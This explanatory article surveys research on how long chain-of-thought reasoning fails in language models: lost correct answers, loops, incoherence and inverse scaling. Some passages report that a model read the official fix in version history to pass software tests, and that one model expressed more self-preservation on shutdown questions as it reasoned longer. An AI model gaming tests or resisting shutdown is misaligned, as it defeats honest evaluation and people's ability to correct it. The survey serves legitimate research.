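# Failures of long reasoning in AI models and how to train against them

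## What long reasoning is and what discipline would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Many of these models now write out long reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. Developers train for this because it usually improves the answer, but sometimes it makes the answer worse or continues long after it has stopped being useful.

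The term "chain of thought" comes from a prompting technique. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) used it for "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and showed that a large enough model would write such steps if its prompt contained a few worked examples. With eight examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model of the time, set a record on a benchmark of math word problems.

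Intermediate steps help because a model computes each new token from all the text before it. Once it has written that 17 × 6 is 102, it can use the 102 in the next line. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models compute about as deeply per token as the models they were trained from, so the improvement comes from the longer text. But a wrong intermediate result also becomes input to everything after it.

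Earlier chat models mostly answered straight away and wrote out steps when a user asked. Reasoning models have learned to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. They first fine-tune it on examples of worked reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to the same survey, the resulting chains contain more exploration of alternatives and more checking than a base model's. By 2026, one model could often answer either with or without a long chain of thought. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists scores for the same models without thinking, at high effort and at maximum effort.

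A reasoning budget, or effort setting, is a choice of how much a model should reason. OpenAI offers developers values from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and describes the setting as guidance on how much to think. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* and concluded that effort acts more like a multiplier on computation than like a ceiling. On programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its mean cost per task rose from $0.27 at the low setting to $1.24 at a high one, and the average run grew from 14.7 calls to the model to 28.4. The model was working as an agent, acting over many turns with tools such as a command line.

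A token budget that the user writes into the prompt has even less effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on two open Qwen3 models. When asked for 256 tokens of reasoning, the models produced 433. They left large budgets unused, and their accuracy stayed flat across all budgets.

### Training by outcome reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. An outcome reward bases that score only on the final result, such as whether a number matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in unusual detail. The researchers skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained a base model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calling the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One training step runs as follows.

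1. The model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. Sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ. Guo and colleagues drew 16 per question and used 32 questions per step.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward. DeepSeek added a reward for format, which required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group and computes an advantage.
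4. An update to the model raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. A cap on the size of the update and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

The advantage of rollout *i*, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and four rollouts end in 12, 15, 9 and 15. Leaving format aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Other splits of the four work out like this:

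| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and the exact numbers depend on their convention for the standard deviation.) Rare results count for more because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of 16, a lone correct rollout gets an advantage of +3.87.

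GRPO can only strengthen what the model has already produced at least once. Hu and colleagues describe an unsettled dispute over whether such training creates new ability or makes existing ability more dependable. Part of the evidence is that a base model can match a trained one if it gets enough tries per problem. The gain on a single try is large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and its responses grew steadily longer during training.

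### What the reward leaves unjudged

The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues chose this design because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict the model, and because they had seen models learn to exploit neural networks that served as judges. These are good reasons, and a rule that compares two numbers is hard to fool. But GRPO in its usual form gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces both errors when two errors in a chain happen to cancel, and it discourages the sound steps of a derivation that goes wrong only at the end.

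*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. There were 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all by small models. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step and then stated a different one.

A model can also pass the check without solving the problem. Sun and colleagues used software tasks whose version history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The model was being tested, not trained, but an outcome reward would have given full reward to runs that passed this way.

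The basic reward also doesn't depend on when the model stops. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct. One gives its answer after 400 tokens, and the other reaches the same answer at the same point but then rechecks it for 20,000 tokens. Both get +1. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the only pressure to finish came from a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. When the developers later doubled that limit, length and accuracy both jumped. They acknowledge that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, still reasons too much about simple questions. *OR Else* cites earlier work that found an optimization bias in GRPO, the training algorithm, that can favor longer responses.

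Some developers now penalize long reasoning during training. In the method that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, the prompt contains an effort number from 1 to 100. The model writes several rollouts at each of a few effort levels, and the algorithm compares rollouts only with others at the same level. Each rollout loses reward in proportion to the length of its reasoning, up to a maximum, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. A long chain therefore loses much more reward at low effort than at high effort. This gives users control over the average length of reasoning. However, the penalty per token is the same for necessary and pointless checks, so it doesn't directly teach the model to tell them apart.

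The reward also leaves out how confident the model should be. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model proved it or guessed it, and whether the response calls it certain or tentative. If the model admits that it doesn't know, it gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so it loses nothing by guessing.

### Average gains and their exceptions

Longer reasoning still helps on average. When DeepSeek raised the effort setting of V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100, mean accuracy on eight demanding benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. DeepSeek had removed version histories and restricted internet access for its coding tests, which removed the most obvious shortcut. The model used about 2.5 times as many output tokens at 100 as at 25, but settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens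 used at the maximum.

The benefit depends heavily on the kind of task. Kelly and colleagues counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts, four at each of four variants. Going from low to high effort raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. That is roughly what one would expect if the model fails on visual tasks because it misreads the images, since writing more text does not correct a detail misread at the start.

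An average gain can also hide losses. Inkling, an open-weight model in Sun and colleagues' study, solved 16 more graduate-level science questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. GPT-5.6-sol went from 76 to 73 solved tasks out of 89 on a command-line benchmark when effort rose from high to extra high, losing eight tasks and gaining five. However, each agent task ran only once per setting, and when the researchers ran four attempts on another benchmark, such reversals appeared about as often as chance would produce. When a model solves a task at low effort and fails it at high effort, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

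Other results are harder to attribute to chance. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared two models on the same 200 questions at low and high effort. Sol improved from 119 correct answers to 148, while Gemini dropped from 31 to 16. The paper suggests that extra reasoning may lead a model to use more details of an image but misread them, and that these errors then spoil later steps, though it did not test this.

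William Tong and Ege Çakar found a larger effect under more controlled conditions. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports their experiments on more than 23 million logic statements. Written reasoning helped when a task contained many varied problems of a few steps each. When a task had little variety and each problem needed a long chain of steps, models that answered directly did better by as much as 50 percentage points. Long reasoning can therefore do systematic harm, and Tong and Çakar theorize that this happens because a long chain dilutes the information that the answer depends on.

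### Epistemic discipline

Final accuracy does not show whether a chain of reasoning went wrong or never had a chance of reaching the right answer. A better standard is how the model reasons along the way. Epistemic discipline here means revising a view when the evidence warrants it, weighing evidence evenly, stopping when more reasoning adds nothing, and stating confidence that matches accuracy.

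All of this can be measured. Researchers can cut a chain of thought at intervals, ask the model for an answer at each cut, and count how often further reasoning turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. They can change which conclusion the prompt favors while keeping the evidence fixed, and see whether the model's answer changes. They can count the tokens that follow the last change of answer. They can also check whether about 80% of the answers a model gave with 80% confidence are correct. Improving on one measure can mean doing worse on another. For example, a model that never revised its answers would never abandon a correct one, but it would never fix a mistake either.

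The definition rests on behavior because the wording of a chain is poor evidence. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages that reconsidered earlier steps, and Guo and colleagues wrote that the model was learning to rethink in "an anthropomorphic tone". But one line of work in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that reflection while answering mostly confirms what the model already had and rarely changes the final output. A "wait" counts as a revision only if it changes something. The word "reasoning" is itself disputed, as John Pavlus describes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

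Mental vocabulary is still hard to avoid, and it does no harm if its meaning stays modest. Saying that a model "doubts" a result means that it questions the result in its text or states less confidence in it. Saying that it "rationalizes" means that it argues in its text for a conclusion that was determined by something other than that argument. These words describe the model's text and actions and don't imply that it has or lacks inner experience.

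Four departures from this standard matter most for long reasoning. Answer loss occurs when a model reaches the correct answer partway through its reasoning but ends with a wrong one. A loop is reasoning that repeats the same text or idea without progress. In rationalization, which papers also call motivated or biased reasoning, the model argues for a conclusion it favors for reasons other than the ones it gives. Overconfidence is a calibration failure in which the model, after long reasoning, states more confidence than its accuracy supports.

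## How further reasoning loses a correct answer

Researchers cannot tell from the final score alone whether a model had a correct answer and then lost it, so they need to know what the model would have answered earlier in its chain of thought.

### Forcing an early answer

They find out by interrupting the model. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

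1. The model reasons about a question as it normally would, and the researchers split the finished chain into steps.
2. They give the model the question again with only the first few steps, then add the marker that normally closes its reasoning and the opening words of an answer.
3. The model completes that answer at once. The researchers repeat this at every cut, including one before the first step.

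If the correct option is C and the model's answers at successive cuts are B, C, C, D, the model lost the correct answer after the third cut.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call losing a correct answer through further reasoning harmful overthinking. They separate it from verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps its correct answer but goes on writing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open model Qwen3 got 55.8% right with its full reasoning chains. Stopping each chain at the first point where the model had the correct answer would have given 77.9%. The model therefore reached a correct answer and then lost it on 22.1% of the GPQA questions. It did the same on 33.3% of the questions in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Nobody can use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires the answer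 key.

One correct cut is also a lenient criterion, because Qwen3's chains on the AIME averaged 372.5 steps and every step was another chance to hit the right number. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, the point after which every forced answer is correct. In any condition of the experiment, at most 18.8% of chains had passed that point halfway through and at most 44.4% had passed it 80% of the way through, so early correct answers were mostly unstable.

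Cutting off a model's reasoning can distort measurements of whether reasoning helps. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested models on a question about getting to a car wash, which they tend to answer with "walk" even though the car has to get there too. In the first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to make this mistake less common. But 35 responses did not commit to an answer, and the limit had cut off 31 of those mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every response finished and the apparent benefit disappeared.

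### Lost answers and lucky guesses

A 2026 test of Google's Gemma 4-12b-it used forced answers on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. Gemma lost a correct answer on 122 of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and on 57 of the 198 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset, or 14.9% overall. In reruns of the questions where it had lost a correct answer, Gemma lost it again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on comparison questions that it had got right or had got wrong throughout.

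The obvious objection is that Gemma may never have had these answers in any useful sense. On a hard question it might guess, land on the correct option at one cut and move off it at the next. Repetition on a rerun does not answer this. A model that guessed afresh among four options at nine cuts, and once more at the end, would hit the correct option at least once and still finish wrong with probability

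(1 − 0.75⁹) × 0.75 ≈ 0.69

and it would do the same on the rerun. The experimenters therefore also counted only losses in which Gemma had given the correct option a probability above 0.9. About a quarter of the reruns still showed one, which is hard to explain by blind guessing.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that if losses were random fluctuation, they should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where it is easier to guess correctly, as on questions with free-form answers. In their tests of models that reason about images, the loss rate was 0.11 for multiple-choice questions and 0.24 for free-form ones. This is evidence against guessing as the whole explanation, although the two formats contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder.

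Neither reply answers a subtler version of the objection, which is that a model can lose a correct answer by chance. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the reasoning chains of two small models at intermediate points and sampled several continuations from each cut. Of 148 cuts with mixed results after four attempts, 55 were still mixed after eight, with three to five successes, so the model was right about half the time from those points. If a forced answer and a completed chain are each correct half the time, independently, then a quarter of attempts will show a correct answer followed by a wrong one, even though no particular step caused the error.

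A better test would first force the model to answer many times from the same point in its reasoning, to check that it reliably gives the correct answer there, and then let it continue reasoning many times from that point. If nine in ten forced answers were right but only half of the continuations ended with the right answer, the further reasoning would have caused the drop. Continuations alone would not be enough, because they would also fail to reproduce a correct answer that had been a lucky guess.

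### How the change happens

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, read by hand 80 reasoning chains in which DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, reached the correct answer to an AIME problem and then lost it. In 54 of these chains (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered its correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it switched to a valid second method but made a mistake carrying it out. The remaining 10 deteriorated into unfocused, repetitive text.

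These researchers controlled the length of reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish, and by ending the reasoning once it reached the budget. Adding "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider, so the method may have produced some of the behavior they then counted. It did not produce all of it, because 71% of 312 long responses that the model wrote without interference contained a phrase such as "let me reconsider".

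The paper's accuracy figures deserve less trust. It reports that accuracy on 60 AIME problems peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. With 60 problems and one deterministic answer to each, accuracy can only move in steps of 1.67 points, so neither number is possible. The counts of lost answers are also odd, because each supposedly covers every loss from a given budget up to the maximum, yet the counts grow as that range shrinks. The hand-read cases show what a loss can look like, but the paper is poor evidence of how often losses happen.

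Caldarella and colleagues used another language model to classify many more cases, 4,842 chains by models that reason about images. The models mostly misread the image on a second look or changed their answer without a good reason. Calculation errors were never the most common kind for any model on any benchmark. In one example, a model correctly said that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although in its own explanation herring would increase. The visual errors fit *CaveBench*'s explanation for Gemini's drop at high effort, an explanation the paper did not test.

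### Stopping before the loss

If a model's internal state showed that it was about to abandon a correct answer, a developer could end the reasoning there. The Gemma experimenters tried this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They collected ten attempts at each of 150 questions, cut each attempt at nine points, and trained linear probes on the resulting 13,500 examples. One kind of probe predicted whether the current answer was correct, another whether it would change, and a third whether a correct current answer would become a wrong final one.

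The probe that predicted any change of answer was the most accurate but the least useful, because a change can also be a correction. Stopping when a probe predicted the loss of a correct answer worked best, but it raised accuracy by at most 5.2%, even on questions chosen for earlier losses, where stopping can help most. Only 1,085 of the examples contained a loss, and in most of those Gemma had given the correct answer with low confidence, so the probe had few clean examples to learn from.

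Detecting that a model has settled on an answer is easier than detecting that the answer is right. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports probes that reliably find the point at which models from several families settle on an answer. Stopping the reasoning there can save tokens, but a probe can't protect a correct answer that the model would later drop unless it can also tell correct answers from wrong ones.

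Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that needs no probe and ends the reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. With that number set to five, the average chain shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of lost answers rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rule stopped some chains when the model had settled on a wrong answer that it would have corrected later.

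Probes have a further problem, which Bulut works out in detail. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. When the attempts come from many problems, the pooled score is a mixture:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and a probe can score very well by recognizing which problems are hard. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning scored 0.873, while published probes score from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that reads only the first four tokens of the reasoning. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem.

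Bulut notes that this does not rule out useful probes at later points, after the model has produced an answer. But the Gemma probes were trained on questions selected according to how well the model had answered them, so some of their accuracy could come from recognizing difficult questions.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning scores worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They varied reasoning length in a controlled setup and a natural one. In the controlled setup, they gave Claude and open-weight models a keyword, ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and a number of tokens to use, and they set OpenAI's models to different built-in effort levels. In the natural setup, they specified no budget, sampled five responses per question and sorted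 them by length.

The simplest task begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In between, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, such as a 40% probability that the apple is of a particular variety. With little or no reasoning, models answered almost perfectly. When they reasoned at length, they typically worked the irrelevant detail into a calculation, considered the simple count, then returned to the detail and gave a wrong number. Gema and colleagues note that the models try to use everything in the prompt. This works for most exam questions, where every number matters, but it fails here because longer reasoning gives the models more chances to use the 40%.

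The study identifies five failure modes, each of which appeared in only some models or conditions.

| Task | Failure with longer reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors | Claude models used irrelevant details more | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% |
| Counting questions worded like famous paradoxes | OpenAI's models ignored unrelated distractors better but applied complex solutions to familiar wording | o3 improved when extra distractors hid the paradox |
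| Predicting grades from students' habits | Predictions moved from sensible features to spurious ones | Opus 4 relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress |
| Logic grid puzzles | Models lost focus and second-guessed sound deductions | Accuracy fell with length in the natural setup |
| Questions about being shut down | A model expressed more self-preservation | Claude Sonnet 4's accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% |

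The grade task also suggests that examples in the prompt can help. When the prompt contained 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, Opus 4 kept relying mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, at every reasoning budget. The shutdown result is the narrowest of the five. Only Sonnet 4 showed it consistently, o3 moved slightly in the opposite direction, and most other safety questions gave flat or noisy trends.

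Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the effect. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models kept their high accuracy as their reasoning got longer. The nine models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1.

Most of the evidence for newer models is benchmark scores at different effort settings. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, at extra-high effort, "with maximum effort performing comparably". Anthropic's charts also show that Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 both scored lower at maximum effort than at extra-high effort on FrontierCode Main, another coding benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort.

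Other results for the same generation of models suggest the opposite. On Diamond, the harder subset of FrontierCode, scores rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). Kelly and colleagues likewise found that high effort greatly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's performance on easy questions in mathematics and symbol manipulation, the kind of questions where one might expect overthinking.

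A lower average at maximum effort is weak evidence that models lose correct answers. Nobody made the models answer partway through these runs, so it is unknown whether they had a correct answer earlier. Some runs may instead have run out of tokens or time before finishing. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on a mathematics olympiad at high effort because higher settings sometimes exceeded the token limit. It also warns that fixed time limits on a command-line benchmark penalize slow generation.

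### Consistent and scattered errors

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One gives the same wrong answer every time, and the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose that, over many attempts at a question, a model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.8. In a simplified version that looks only at that option, the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the probabilities scatter with a variance of 0.06, the error is 0.10 and the incoherence is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. A better model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance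 of 0.04 has half the error but an incoherence of 0.8. Incoherence therefore describes the kind of error and can rise while accuracy improves. (The paper's main results use a version based on information theory, and squared error gave similar ones.)

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Their tasks included GPQA, software engineering and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or with the number of actions in the software tasks. Difficulty could have explained this, since the questions with the longest chains were also the hardest. So the researchers split the responses to each GPQA question at that question's median length. The longer responses were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

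Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets let models backtrack and correct themselves better, but the developers have not published how their budgets work.

Scattered errors are easier to repair than consistent ones. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. A developer can average answers to an exam question, but an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a message usually can't go back and average over other attempts.

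### Whether length is the cause

Question difficulty could also explain much of the evidence so far. A question that is hard for a model may lead to both a long chain and a wrong answer, without the length itself doing any harm. In Zhou and colleagues' unforced responses, accuracy was 71.9% below 4,000 tokens and 44.7% above 12,000, as one would expect if the model writes more about harder problems. Difficulty might also explain a result from Caldarella and colleagues, who found that the probability of a model still being correct dropped to about 0.2 over the 100 steps after its first correct answer. Only chains that continue for 100 more steps contribute to that 0.2 figure, and those probably come from the hardest questions.

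Comparing responses to the same question controls for differences between questions, but not between attempts. An early error may lead to contradictions that take more reasoning to resolve, in which case the error causes the length. To rule this out, an experimenter has to set the length.

| Study | How length varied | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues, natural | Sorted responses to the same question | Lower accuracy on many of the tasks |
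| Hägele and colleagues, natural | Split responses at each question's median | Similar accuracy, higher incoherence |
| Gema and colleagues, controlled | Requested a budget | Lower accuracy for Claude with distractors, mixed on logic puzzles |
| Hägele and colleagues, budgets | Set the reasoning budget | Higher accuracy, mostly lower incoherence |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Added "Wait" | Accuracy rose, then fell |
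| Bulut | Set a token limit for fresh attempts | Large gain for one model, none for the other |

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. The intervention used to lengthen the chains caused that fall, but it changed more than their length. It repeatedly made the model continue when it would have stopped, and added a hint that something was wrong.

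Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by variance. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line, the model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ_π², and the reward is another bell curve with variance σ_r² whose center is a distance d away. The expected reward is

exp(−d² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²))) / √(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²))

and it is highest where σ_r² + σ_π² = d². With d = 2 and σ_r² = 1, a model does best with a variance of 3. Below that, more scatter helps it hit the target by chance, and above it the answers spread too thinly. If the model is already on target, any added scatter hurts. The researchers did measure more varied answers after each "Wait", but only in their smallest model. The early gains in accuracy could equally come from corrected mistakes, so their conclusion that these gains are an illusion goes further than the evidence.

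Bulut's experiment interferes less, giving each model fresh attempts at the same problems under limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. On problems that needed more than trivial reasoning, the share that Ministral-3 3B could solve rose from 0% to 79%. Gemma-4 E4B, the other small model, stayed at 10–12%. Its success rate on some problems fell with a larger limit, and on five of 40 it fell by at least 50 percentage points. Bulut reads this as overthinking. But with only four attempts per limit, a problem that the model solves half the time would show such a drop between two given limits about 14% of the time by chance.

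The best evidence that reasoning itself can do harm comes from cases where Gema and colleagues' two setups agree. On the counting task, Opus 4 lost accuracy both in its naturally longer responses and when the researchers requested more reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses grew naturally longer, but requesting more reasoning produced no such decline, so the length was probably a symptom of confusion. Even the controlled setup is imperfect, since "ultrathink" may imply that the question is harder than it looks, and actual length followed the requested budget only loosely.

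On ordinary benchmarks, long reasoning thus seems to be mostly a sign that the model is already having trouble with the problem. It seems to cause errors when the prompt contains something the model can misuse, or when someone makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped. A fixed shorter limit would be a poor remedy in either case. With one, Ministral-3 would have failed most of the problems it could otherwise solve, and a model that was already reasoning badly would still be doing so when it reached the limit.

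## Loops and failure to stop

Some chains of thought reach the token limit without settling on an answer. The model may write the same sentence over and over. It may repeat the same ideas in new words, which a search for repeated text will miss. Or it may find that the question cannot be answered, because a number is missing, for example, and keep working on it anyway.

Returning to an earlier idea counts as looping only if it leads to no progress. Hu and colleagues cite studies that draw chains of thought as graphs, grouping similar steps into one node. In these graphs, reasoning models return to earlier nodes more often than base models do, and the number of these cycles correlates with performance.

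### How often models repeat themselves

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive pieces of text) appeared at least 20 times. A looser criterion, ten repeats of a 10-gram, raised the looping rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they read were harmless, such as a formula that the model kept using.

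They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. A model gives every possible next token a probability. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token.

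All nine models looped at low temperature, and they looped less as it rose. With greedy decoding the rates were:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

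Within a family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that they were trained on its responses. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop equally rarely, so the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% suggests that the student failed to learn something. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the only pair that allows a comparison, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning.

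Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and in 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating lines that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they reached that point more often when the problem was easy.

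### Why a model prefers the easy step

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher either takes the next real step or restates a known fact. Restating is easy to imitate. The next step depends on the problem, and a student may be unable to tell the right one from several plausible candidates. Training rewards it for predicting the teacher's text, so its best policy is to spread its probability over all of them. Pipis and colleagues prove that if the teacher restates with probability p and the student cannot distinguish n candidate steps, the student learns

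P(restate) = p and P(each candidate) = (1 − p) / n

Suppose the teacher restates with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise chooses evenly among n = 5 candidate next steps, so each candidate has probability 0.14. The teacher moves forward 70% of the time, but a student that learns these probabilities and always picks the most likely option will restate. This leaves it in the same position, so it restates again.

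To test this, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on walks through a graph. A start node leads to a hub, which has five paths to five endpoints, one of which is the goal. At every node, the training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which path to take at the hub. With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% expected from choosing a path at random. With shorter paths, the model learned to choose correctly and the loops almost disappeared.

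A test on a real model gives some evidence of the same thing. On a problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3 1.5B kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the chain where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from the teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's. This fits the explanation well, but the test covered only one problem.

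### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

The idealized student from the formula shows what temperature does at the hub:

| Temperature | Back to the start | Correct path | Each wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 14% |

A higher temperature gets the student away from the hub but never makes the correct path more likely than a wrong one. With six options, the correct path's probability can't exceed one in six at any temperature, compared with 70% in the training walks.

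The trained model behaved similarly. At higher temperatures it looped far less, but its accuracy rose only to about chance. It did better after the researchers added walks that sometimes took a wrong path and came back, because it could then try again. At T = 1 this version reached the goal in 72.25% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would need 24.6. The OpenThinker3 models likewise kept writing longer responses than QwQ-32B at temperatures where they had almost stopped looping.

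Temperature works much better when the underlying error is small. In another experiment, the training walks picked among the five paths at random and returned to the start after each wrong endpoint, so the model only had to learn to give each path 20%. It came close, but the paths it slightly favored on one visit to the hub tended to stay ahead on the next. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into repeated trips down the same wrong path, and the model reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases. At every positive temperature tested it reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at T = 1 its walks were as short as the teacher's. (These graph results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed a padding bug and retrained the models.)

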